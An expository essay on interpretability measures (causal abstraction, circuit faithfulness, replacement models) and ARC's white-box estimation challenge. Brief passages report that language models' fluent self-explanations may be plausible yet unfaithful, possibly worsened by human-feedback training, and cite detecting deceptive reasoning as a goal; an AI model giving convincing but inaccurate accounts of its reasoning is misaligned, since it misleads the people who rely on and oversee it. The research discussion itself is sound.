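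The choice already affects results on larger models. Two methods that train with non-linear steps raised the average score for identifying a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues welcome the gain but warn that such methods may find features the model doesn't contain. The simpler of the two did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

### Several explanations at once

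Restricting the maps still doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right outputs by themselves, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for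 each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

The problem arises partly because XOR has only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, which leaves few observations that could rule an explanation out. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. It is not known whether large language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues reasonably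 ask anyone who thinks these models don't to show why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two explanations both predict what the network does and both let engineers control it, either is good enough, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This works for an engineer who wants a particular result, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model is reasoning deceptively, because explanations that predict and control the network equally well could give different answers.

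Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter tests, but preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. That would bring current practice closer to the full definition of causal abstraction, which IIA implements only in part.

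### Intervention scores are averages too

IIA is an expected value, and researchers nearly always estimate it by sampling. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit for a wide range of intervention tests, including causal scrubbing. To know a score to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to test

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

swaps. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400.

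So intervention tests can miss rare cases as easily as black-box sampling can. Asiaee describes typical practice as a few thousand interventions and a single reported score. If an explanation fails on one swap in a million, 3,000 tests have a 99.7% chance of showing no failure. It takes about 3 million tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Asiaee's method lets testers concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the score still applies to the original distribution. This finds failures sooner if the testers have some idea where to look, which they wouldn't in the RSA-2048 case.

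The score also depends on which swaps the researchers choose, and the theory doesn't specify which to use, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Swapping each variable with probability 0.5 is a much harsher test than swapping each with probability 0.1, which is a mild disturbance, and an explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other.

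A stricter alternative is to score an explanation by its worst error instead of its average. That would penalize rare failures, but someone has to find them first. The four-bit network has 256 pairs of base and source inputs to check, while a network with 100 input bits has about 10⁶⁰.

### Estimates for altered networks

A correct causal explanation can sometimes make estimation easy. Geiger and colleagues' version of the comparison task uses three shapes instead of bits. Two random shapes match with probability 1/3, so both pairs are equal with probability 1/9 and both are unequal with probability 4/9. Anyone who knows that the network implements the algorithm can add these to get an expected output of 5/9 without running the network.

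An approximate explanation is less useful. If the algorithm matches the network on 99% of ordinary inputs, its average can be off by a percentage point, the same error that sampling achieves with 2,500 runs. An error of that size makes the estimate worthless for a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million.

Conversely, an estimator can use little compute without identifying any causal variable. Cumulant propagation never identifies a neuron as the one that checks whether a equals b, but we can still change the weights and run it again to estimate the effect. Deleting the neuron ReLU(−x) from the |x| − 1 network lowers the expected output from 0.167 to 0.083. Cumulant propagation with covariances gives 0.153 before the deletion and 0.046 after it, so it gets the direction right but overstates the drop by more than a quarter. Its estimate is as accurate as 645 random runs on the intact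 network, but only as accurate as 49 on the altered one.

Accuracy on the original network therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on altered versions, which is a reason to test both. ARC's principle already allows this. The context, which is drawn only after the advice is written, could specify an intervention by listing which neurons to replace and which source input to take their activations from. The estimator would then have to predict the average output after the swap as well as sampling does. The advice couldn't list all the answers, because even in an MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons, the number of ways to choose which ones to replace has 309 digits.

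This combined test would be harder to pass by luck than a test of one average, and it would reward an estimator for getting the network's mechanisms right. As with ARC's own condition, an estimator could still pass while failing on a rare but important swap. The estimator also wouldn't need to be a simple algorithm, since it could recalculate every altered network from the weights. It would then be handling the low-level causal facts that Geiger and colleagues think people need to see beyond. ARC could accept that, since it doesn't expect people to read its explanations.

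It would also avoid the problem of non-uniqueness. The 159 perfect mappings for the XOR network attach different meanings to its neurons, but the network produces only one output after a given swap. An estimator has to get that output right, which it can do without choosing among the mappings.

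## The rival view: understanding as a faithful explanation

An estimator could predict the output correctly after every swap without giving people an explanation they can read. Suppose the bank's network turns down a loan applicant, and the bank tells the applicant that their income was too low. The applicant will expect to get the loan after a pay rise, but the rise won't help if the network actually based its decision on postcode. The bank's explanation is useful only if it reflects what the network computed, and it then also helps people predict what the network will do next. Under the faithfulness criterion, people understand a network when they have such an explanation.

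Faithful explanation is probably closer to what most people mean by understanding than the other three criteria are. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on psychology to argue that people use explanations to build a better mental model of how something makes decisions, to check or correct someone else's model, to assign blame, and to persuade. Of these uses, only persuasion works as well with a false explanation as with a true one.

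### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst case may be a convincing but unfaithful explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

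People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone able to tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers that came with meaningful words, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

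Language models can also explain their own answers, usually fluently. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may make these explanations less faithful, presumably because people reward what sounds right to them.

If a computer can run an explanation, such as a set of rules, researchers can count how often its output agrees with the model's. Disagreement shows that the explanation is unfaithful, but an unfaithful explanation can still agree with the model on every input. The two algorithms for the four-bit network in the previous section agree with it on all 16 inputs, and only one of them describes how it works.

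Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere because explanations simplify, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes how to measure the degree as an open problem, because the existing measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

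### How much of the performance a circuit keeps

The most common measure applies to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe carry out some task. The researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the current input. They then measure how much of the network's performance survives:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

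Here m measures performance, N is the intact network, C is the network with only the circuit left working, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated.

The most-studied task is the one from Sutter and colleagues' experiments with language models, where the model has to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John were cooking, and John handed a spoon to". The model scores every possible next word, and m can be the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Suppose this margin is 3 in the intact network and 2 with only the circuit working. With everything ablated it is −2, because the replacement activations come from a sentence whose answer is "John". The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some parts of a network lower this margin. A circuit that leaves them out might have a margin of 4, for a faithfulness of 1.2.

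The best-known circuit for this task, in GPT-2, originally scored 87% under a simpler version of the formula that leaves out m(∅). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured it with small changes to the method. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%. Ablating with activations from other sentences instead of averages over many sentences lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

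The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the network's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found a few individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the network fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

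Some of these choices have no right answer. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text, so replacing that connection's activations with those from another text changes nothing. This makes the connection seem unnecessary. But setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

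### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Since then, researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by agreeing on conventions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and a small set of models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1. It also specifies, for each test input, which other input supplies the replacement activations.

Each method must produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and compute two scores from the curve, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. The area under the curve is high when the circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the network. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance, is zero when every circuit performs exactly as the network does.

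Randomly chosen circuits have a distance of about 0.7, roughly what we would expect if a circuit recovered nothing until it contained half the connections. In that case, the gap would be 1 across the first half of the range and average 0.5 across the second half, for an overall average of 0.75.

EAP-IG-inputs, the best method on average in the original benchmark, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the margin. This takes far fewer runs than testing connections one by one. In a shared task later in 2025, three teams entered eight more methods for finding circuits. One of the strongest, a hybrid ensemble, averages the importance scores from four methods. Another improves the selection of connections, partly by discarding those that help on some samples of the data and hurt on others. The table gives some of the distances Arad and colleagues report, where lower is better.

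| Method | Names task, GPT-2 | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | no entry |
| Improved selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

On the other score, the area under the curve, the hybrid ensemble did best on the names task in GPT-2, with 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare how much computation the methods needed.

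A distance of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because large circuits account for most of the area. If every circuit with up to 0.5% of the connections recovered nothing, and every circuit with 1% or more were perfect, the distance would still be below 0.01. But a person could hope to read only the small circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes one project in which the circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

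Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. The method that tests every connection individually scored 0.28, although it had one of the lowest distances on the names task in GPT-2. They suggest that it scored poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Whatever the reason, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model can miss the real mechanism in another.

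The benchmark makes scores comparable, but it can't show that its conventions are right. Mueller and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement inputs largely defines the task, as Miller and colleagues had found.

### Predicting from a description

Many explanations are in words, such as "this neuron responds to Colorado". Researchers can't run a sentence like that as a program, so they give it to a reader and measure how well the reader predicts what the neuron does. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader make such predictions. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. The reader can also be another language model.

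For example, suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "They left Colorado for Utah" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A reader who knows only the description might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.97, so the description scores well even though it misses the weak response to Utah.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of individual neurons in several ways, including simulation, and concludes that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado but also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A description that mentioned only Colorado could predict the neuron's activations well on most text samples, because few would contain the rare case.

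A description that predicts when a neuron activates may also fail to predict what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so a reader might use it to predict the neuron's activations without learning how the neuron affects the output.

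### Replacement models

A more ambitious approach is to build a readable copy of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this by replacing a language model's MLP layers with millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each position in a text. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The paper calls this set of features a cross-layer transcoder, and the model that uses it a replacement model.

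For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences other features and the output. When the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each leads through features that promote the word's first letter.

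The graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only if the two work alike. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts where the original, an 18-layer model, predicted the next word correctly but without much confidence. The largest replacement model made the same top prediction 50% of the time.

To match the original network more closely, they add a correction at every layer for whatever the features missed on that prompt. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The outputs then match exactly, but this isn't evidence of faithfulness because the corrections guarantee it.

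Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the output the features account for. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the words of the prompt through features, and the rest came from the corrections. They also altered features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

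Copying the attention patterns also leaves a gap in the explanation. One prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three options. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the text around option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Others have since built similar models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reached about 80% on the same measure of influence with GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the idea to an image generator, replacing all 32 MLPs it targeted without adding corrections. The images kept their composition, style and object placement, but fine details such as textures and small objects changed.

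In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata objects that this approach trains a second model and studies that, usually ignoring the original. The alternative is to use the network's own neurons, which many researchers had thought too tangled to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

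The choice between the two also depends on how one measures faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to adjust the result. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, but the transcoders reproduced the network's internal activations more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders learn makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

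### When the whole network is the explanation

If the circuit C is the whole network N, the formula gives a faithfulness of exactly 1, but nobody learns anything from using the whole network as its own explanation. Miller and colleagues mention this problem and credit the point to an earlier research agenda by Lee Sharkey. The other measures have the same problem. A reader who is allowed to run the network can predict everything it does, and a replacement model that keeps every neuron matches the original perfectly.

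Faithfulness alone doesn't account for an explanation's size or the computation it needs. Mueller and colleagues take size into account by scoring circuits at many sizes. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) instead fix a size and look for the part of the network that best approximates the full network's output. They found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the model's predictions for the most likely next words.

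Researchers can also fix how faithful an explanation must be and measure how large it has to be. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in one language model, which raised its loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took that 2.9% as the limit and measured how many neurons 23 other open models needed for each token. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed only 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, so reading them would take far more work.

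ARC's test limits computation, so someone who offers the whole network as its own explanation can only run it on random inputs until the compute budget runs out. This is black-box sampling, so the empty explanation gets exactly the baseline score.

A faithful circuit can still fail this test. Suppose a circuit takes a hundredth as much compute to run as the full network, and its average output differs from the network's by a tenth of the standard deviation of the network's output. However many inputs we run the circuit on, the mean squared error of its estimate can't fall below V/100, where V is the variance of the network's output. Averaging 100 runs of the full network gives the same error. So if we have enough compute for more than about 100 full runs, sampling the full network gives a better estimate than using the circuit by itself.

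Conversely, cumulant propagation accurately estimates the average output of a wide random MLP, but it doesn't explain why any particular input leads to its output, which is what the loan applicant wanted to know.

Faithfulness has a great practical advantage because researchers can already measure it on large trained models. They only need to run the network with some of its parts replaced. The *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) library supports attribution graphs and interventions, and its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models in inneratom-ai's comparison had up to 35 billion. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' main results against sampling are for random MLPs with a few hundred thousand weights.

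But these measurements apply only to the prompts researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The largest test set for circuits in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has 1,188 prompts, so it would miss rare behaviour just as intervention tests do.

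## Can sampling be beaten without understanding the network?

Some methods beat random sampling with little or no understanding of the network. Small changes to the test exclude some of them. Others are so similar to legitimate methods that we can exclude them only by judging what kind of reasoning should count, which we can't determine from the score.

### Guessing zero

The easiest method is to always answer "zero" without running the network. For an event with a small probability p, this has a lower squared error than sampling until the number of runs N reaches about 1/p. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a box with a four-digit combination lock that may or may not open. If exactly one combination works, p is 1/10,000, and answering "zero" is more accurate than sampling fewer than about 10,000 random combinations. That many tries would be enough to test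 every combination once.

Measuring the error relative to p doesn't fix this, because dividing both squared errors by p² leaves the smaller one smaller. An answer of zero is always wrong by 100%, and sampling with fewer than 1/p runs typically has a relative error above 100%, so relative error shows only that both answers are useless. A test on rare events therefore needs a second requirement, such as coming within 30% of the truth.

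As a different safeguard, ARC's principle requires the estimator to keep up with sampling at every tolerance. A fixed guess has a fixed error, so sampling beats it once the budget exceeds 1/p runs, where p is the event's probability. But if a catastrophe has a probability of one in a trillion, nobody can do that many runs. A tester would have to try the method on more common events and hope that the result carries over.

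A slightly less lazy method wins at every budget. Sample as usual, but multiply the result by

Np/(Np + 1 − p)

before reporting it. This pulls the estimate towards zero and multiplies the mean squared error by the same factor. For the lock, the error is half that of sampling after 10,000 tries and 1% smaller after a million. The formula needs a value for p, but a rough one will do. The method still beats sampling at every budget if the true probability is less than about twice the value used. So a person can meet ARC's conditions on time and error by knowing roughly how rare the event is, and nothing about the lock. Only the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, rules this out.

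### Drawing better samples

Statisticians have many methods, called variance reduction, for getting more accuracy from each run. One is to use antithetic pairs, running the network on both x and −x for each random input x. Any part of the error that changes sign with the input cancels. For the two-neuron network whose expected output is 5.34, this halves the number of runs needed. The method requires only that x and −x be equally likely, so you can use it without looking at the weights.

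Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs evenly, helps when the network's output changes fairly smoothly with the input. Here too, the same points can be used for any network.

A control variate is a second quantity Y that tends to rise and fall with the network's output X, and whose true average is already known. If a batch of samples has too high an average Y, its average X is probably too high as well. The estimate is therefore the batch average of

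X − β(Y − E[Y]),

for a suitable number β. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed to about a fifth.

A control variate can be as opaque as the network. In *Prediction-Enhanced Monte Carlo*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a machine-learning model to predict the result of a slow simulation from a fast one, and use the predictions as a control variate. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Applied to a neural network, the same method would use one network that nobody understands to estimate the average output of another.

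Importance sampling changes the distribution of the inputs so that the ones that matter appear more often, then weights each result to correct for the change. As QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* explains, ordinary sampling can fail because it rarely visits a region that contributes a lot to the average. For example, the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million, and ordinary sampling needs nearly 4 billion draws to estimate it with a relative error of 3%. If we draw from a bell curve centred on 5 instead, half the draws exceed 5. We give each of those draws x the weight e^(12.5 − 5x) and every other draw a weight of zero, and reach the same accuracy with about 6,300 draws.

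That works because we know where to look, but for a language model, somebody has to find the inputs that make the event likely. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular unlikely token. The true probabilities, which they had measured with about 4 billion runs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

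Each method then got about 65,000 runs. To find tokens that made the target more likely, the importance samplers used gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The competing white-box methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated to its tail. Both kinds beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling involved some understanding here, since the gradients come from the weights and show which tokens cause the event. But this knowledge depends on finding examples of the event, which nobody could do in the RSA-2048 case.

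One reply to all these methods is to require an estimator to beat the best known sampler instead of ordinary sampling. But whether someone counts as understanding a network would then depend on which samplers statisticians had invented so far.

### Fitted constants and learned corrections

An estimator can also avoid sampling a network if its designer has already sampled similar ones. In ARC's 2026 contest on random MLPs, one entrant found that the estimates from second-order cumulant propagation, which tracks means and covariances, were consistently about 0.8% too high. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992, a factor nobody has derived mathematically, cut the mean squared error to about a third. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the methods used, the corrected estimates were as accurate as those from third-order propagation and took a five-hundredth of the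 compute.

Other entrants trained small models to predict and remove their estimator's error. Most of these corrections failed on networks outside the training set, and one slightly increased the error. Corrections worked better when entrants fitted one at each layer, using estimates that already included the earlier corrections. One such system improved on its starting point by a factor of about 8.

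In the extreme case, the "correction" is a list of memorised answers. Entrants could see their scores on 50 public networks, and one asked in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* whether submissions were allowed to overfit to these. The entrant had noticed a submission that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but the same amount on every private one. AIcrowd planned for this by basing the final ranking on fresh networks generated from a secret seed. This defeats memorisation and is a practical version of ARC's requirement that the questions be unforeseen.

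It doesn't rule out the factor of 0.992, which works as well on any fresh network drawn in the same way. The factor reflects a general property of random networks of a certain shape, found by experiment. Cumulant propagation also relies on a general property of random networks, that the sum entering each neuron nearly follows a bell curve, but the central limit theorem explains that property.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

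The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd allowed any method in their contest, including sampling. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organisers wanted whatever performed best, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average activation of every neuron. Only the last layer counted towards the ranking. The score was

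mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used and B is the budget, both in FLOPs. Lower is better. Doubling the number of samples halves the error but doubles the cost, so above 10% of the budget a sampler's score doesn't depend on how many samples it takes. To improve, it has to get more accuracy from each FLOP.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced a depth of 32 for the first prize round, still at width 256. After that round, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling.

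*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entrant who spent most of their effort on second-order cumulant propagation and believed, because of a misread table, that it was winning. The entrant tried three more accurate formulas for the effect of ReLU on the covariance of two neurons. All three made the final estimates worse, and the exact formula was the worst. Knowing more about this step lowered the score because the crude formula's error had partly cancelled another error.

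The entrant then switched to antithetic pairs of inputs, adjusted so that each batch's covariances exactly matched those of the intended distribution. The entrant reported that this scored 23 times better than the analytic method and 2.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) is an even clearer case of beating sampling without understanding the network. This entry evaluated every network on the same carefully spaced set of input directions, chosen without using the network's weights, and scored 4.2 times better than the organisers' sampling reference. According to the census, the set has 66,048 directions and gives the exact average over all directions for any polynomial of degree up to five. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide version of these networks, no fixed set of that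 many directions, averaged with non-negative weights, could do more than about 0.02% better.

Team Puffi's method had the lowest score of any published method in the census, about seven times better than ordinary sampling. It combined a similar set of directions with a control variate calculated by cumulant propagation through the first nine layers. Two entries on the public leaderboard had far lower scores, but they disappeared when the organisers rescored the leaderboard, and the census found no technical explanation for them.

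### A change of shape

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The table compares scores from the two phases, in billionths. The Phase 1 scores come from the three write-ups above, and the Phase 2 scores come from *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a one-person team that was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September 2026.

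| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Network runs the budget allows | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Score of ordinary sampling | 647 | about 1,200 |
| Score of second-order cumulant propagation | 6,620 | 393 |
| Score of third-order propagation with a fitted fourth order | 1,653 | 5.4 |

In Phase 1, second-order propagation scored ten times worse than sampling. In Phase 2 it scored three times better, and 504aldo's more elaborate version scored about 200 times better.

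The ratio of depth to width explains most of this. Both budgets allow about 65,000 runs, so sampling is equally accurate in both phases relative to the variance of the output. Under Wu and colleagues' conjecture, the relative error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ, where K is the highest order of statistic it tracks. Reducing the ratio from 1/8 to 1/64 lowers that limit by a factor of 64 for K = 2 and 512 for K = 3.

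The second-order scores fit this fairly well. The program uses less than a tenth of the budget, so its squared error is ten times its score. That error was about 100 times that of full-budget sampling in Phase 1 and about 3 times in Phase 2, a thirtyfold improvement relative to sampling. Higher-order statistics also help less in deeper networks. One entrant found that adding third-order statistics reduced the error by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32.

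So the same algorithm passes the test on one shape of network and fails it on another. This could be a reasonable result, because a deep, narrow network has more interactions that low-order statistics leave out. However, the organisers chose the second shape to suit one family of methods, which makes sense in a contest meant to improve them. The Phase 2 scores therefore can't show that mechanistic estimators beat sampling in general.

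504aldo's estimator also depends on a pattern whose cause its designer calls an open question. Tracking the fourth-order statistics in full would have used nearly the entire compute budget. 504aldo found that the part of them the calculation needs is almost proportional to the covariances, so a single number per layer, fitted to eight public networks, can replace it. This shortcut halved the error without using more compute.

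When another entrant tested the rule in a different program, the rule explained 99.8% of the variation in the first layer but only 4.5% in the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the two programs measured different quantities, and that the rule explained at least 95% of the variation in the quantity it was meant to describe from the third layer on. The exchange exposed a labelling mistake in the write-up, which 504aldo corrected. The final error is better evidence for the rule. It is 22 billionths with the shortcut, 20 billionths with the full calculation and 42 billionths with neither.

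504aldo published the code, which Claude had written under 504aldo's direction, and another entrant later counted 13 identical copies submitted from other accounts. Someone else changed one number that controls how finely the program divides its matrix multiplications. The estimates were as accurate as before, but the program ran more efficiently, which improved the score by 3.5%. The person reported gaining fourteen places. A score is weak evidence of what the submitter understands, though ARC is looking for understanding in the algorithm rather than in the submitter.

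The final ranking depends on the run on unseen networks. Entrants expected to learn the winners' names on 15 November 2026, but AIcrowd does not seem to have published the ranking by early December. All the scores here come from the entrants themselves or the public leaderboard.

### Applying the principle to the sampler

ARC believes that mechanistic estimators can beat every sampling method, however sophisticated. It argues informally that a sophisticated sampler gains its advantage by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator could also exploit.

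Phase 1 partly supports this. Structure can make sampling more efficient without replacing it. Some of the best samplers used the weights to sort neurons into nearly always off, nearly always on and in between, and saved their samples for the last group. The fixed set of directions relies on the fact that the contest's networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output, and one can average over the length of the input exactly. That leaves an average over all directions in 256 dimensions. A mechanistic estimator could in principle calculate this too, but none of the published ones came close to the accuracy of trying 66,048 directions.

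ARC also has a more formal argument, which applies the matching sampling principle to the sampler itself.

1. Take any sampler S that receives a network M_θ and some random bits r, and returns an unbiased estimate of the network's expected output.
2. Treat the whole sampler as a new network, M′_θ(r) = S(M_θ, r). One run of M′ is one complete use of the sampler, including all its runs of M.
3. The expected output of M′ is the same as that of M, because the sampler is unbiased. The variance of M′ is the sampler's mean squared error.
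4. Apply the principle to M′ with a tolerance of ε = 1. It promises a mechanistic estimator that takes at most a fixed multiple of the sampler's time and has a squared error no larger than the sampler's.

If the principle is true, every unbiased sampler can be matched by a mechanistic method that is at least as accurate in roughly the same time. This includes the importance samplers that performed best in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

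The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that the argument could produce a different estimator for every budget, when ARC wants one that works for all of them. Under its principle, each architecture has one estimator, but a sampler that takes twice as many samples is a different M′. ARC runs into the same problem when it tries to remove the tolerance from the principle by treating a batch of runs as a single network.

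The requirement that the sampler be unbiased matters less. If the sampler has some bias, the promised estimator targets a slightly wrong average, but its squared error is still at most twice the sampler's. The argument even applies to the person who always answers "zero". M′ then outputs 0 every time, so the promised estimator also outputs 0 and matches the trick without anyone learning anything about the lock.

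The principle allows a mechanistic method a fixed multiple of the sampler's time. It therefore gave no reason to expect a mechanistic method to win Phase 1, and the Phase 1 results don't refute it. A mechanistic estimator as accurate as Team Puffi's sampler but ten times slower would have lost even to ordinary sampling.

The argument also assumes that every sampler has a mechanistic rival, which a sceptic would question. It shows how strong ARC's conjecture is, because a single sampler without such a rival would refute the conjecture, but it gives no independent reason to think that these rivals exist.

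### What the word "mechanistic" decides

ARC's remaining reply is that samplers are not candidates, because the principle requires a mechanistic estimator. This works, but it means that the score can't define understanding by itself. It only measures the progress of methods that are already eligible because they are mechanistic. skye_nygaard's entry beat sampling comfortably but isn't eligible, while second-order cumulant propagation is eligible even in Phase 1, where it lost badly.

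The Alignment Research Center has this requirement because it hopes that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. There is no reason to expect the same of a fixed set of input directions. If this is right, the requirement identifies methods that will succeed where sampling can't, and researchers can test whether they do.

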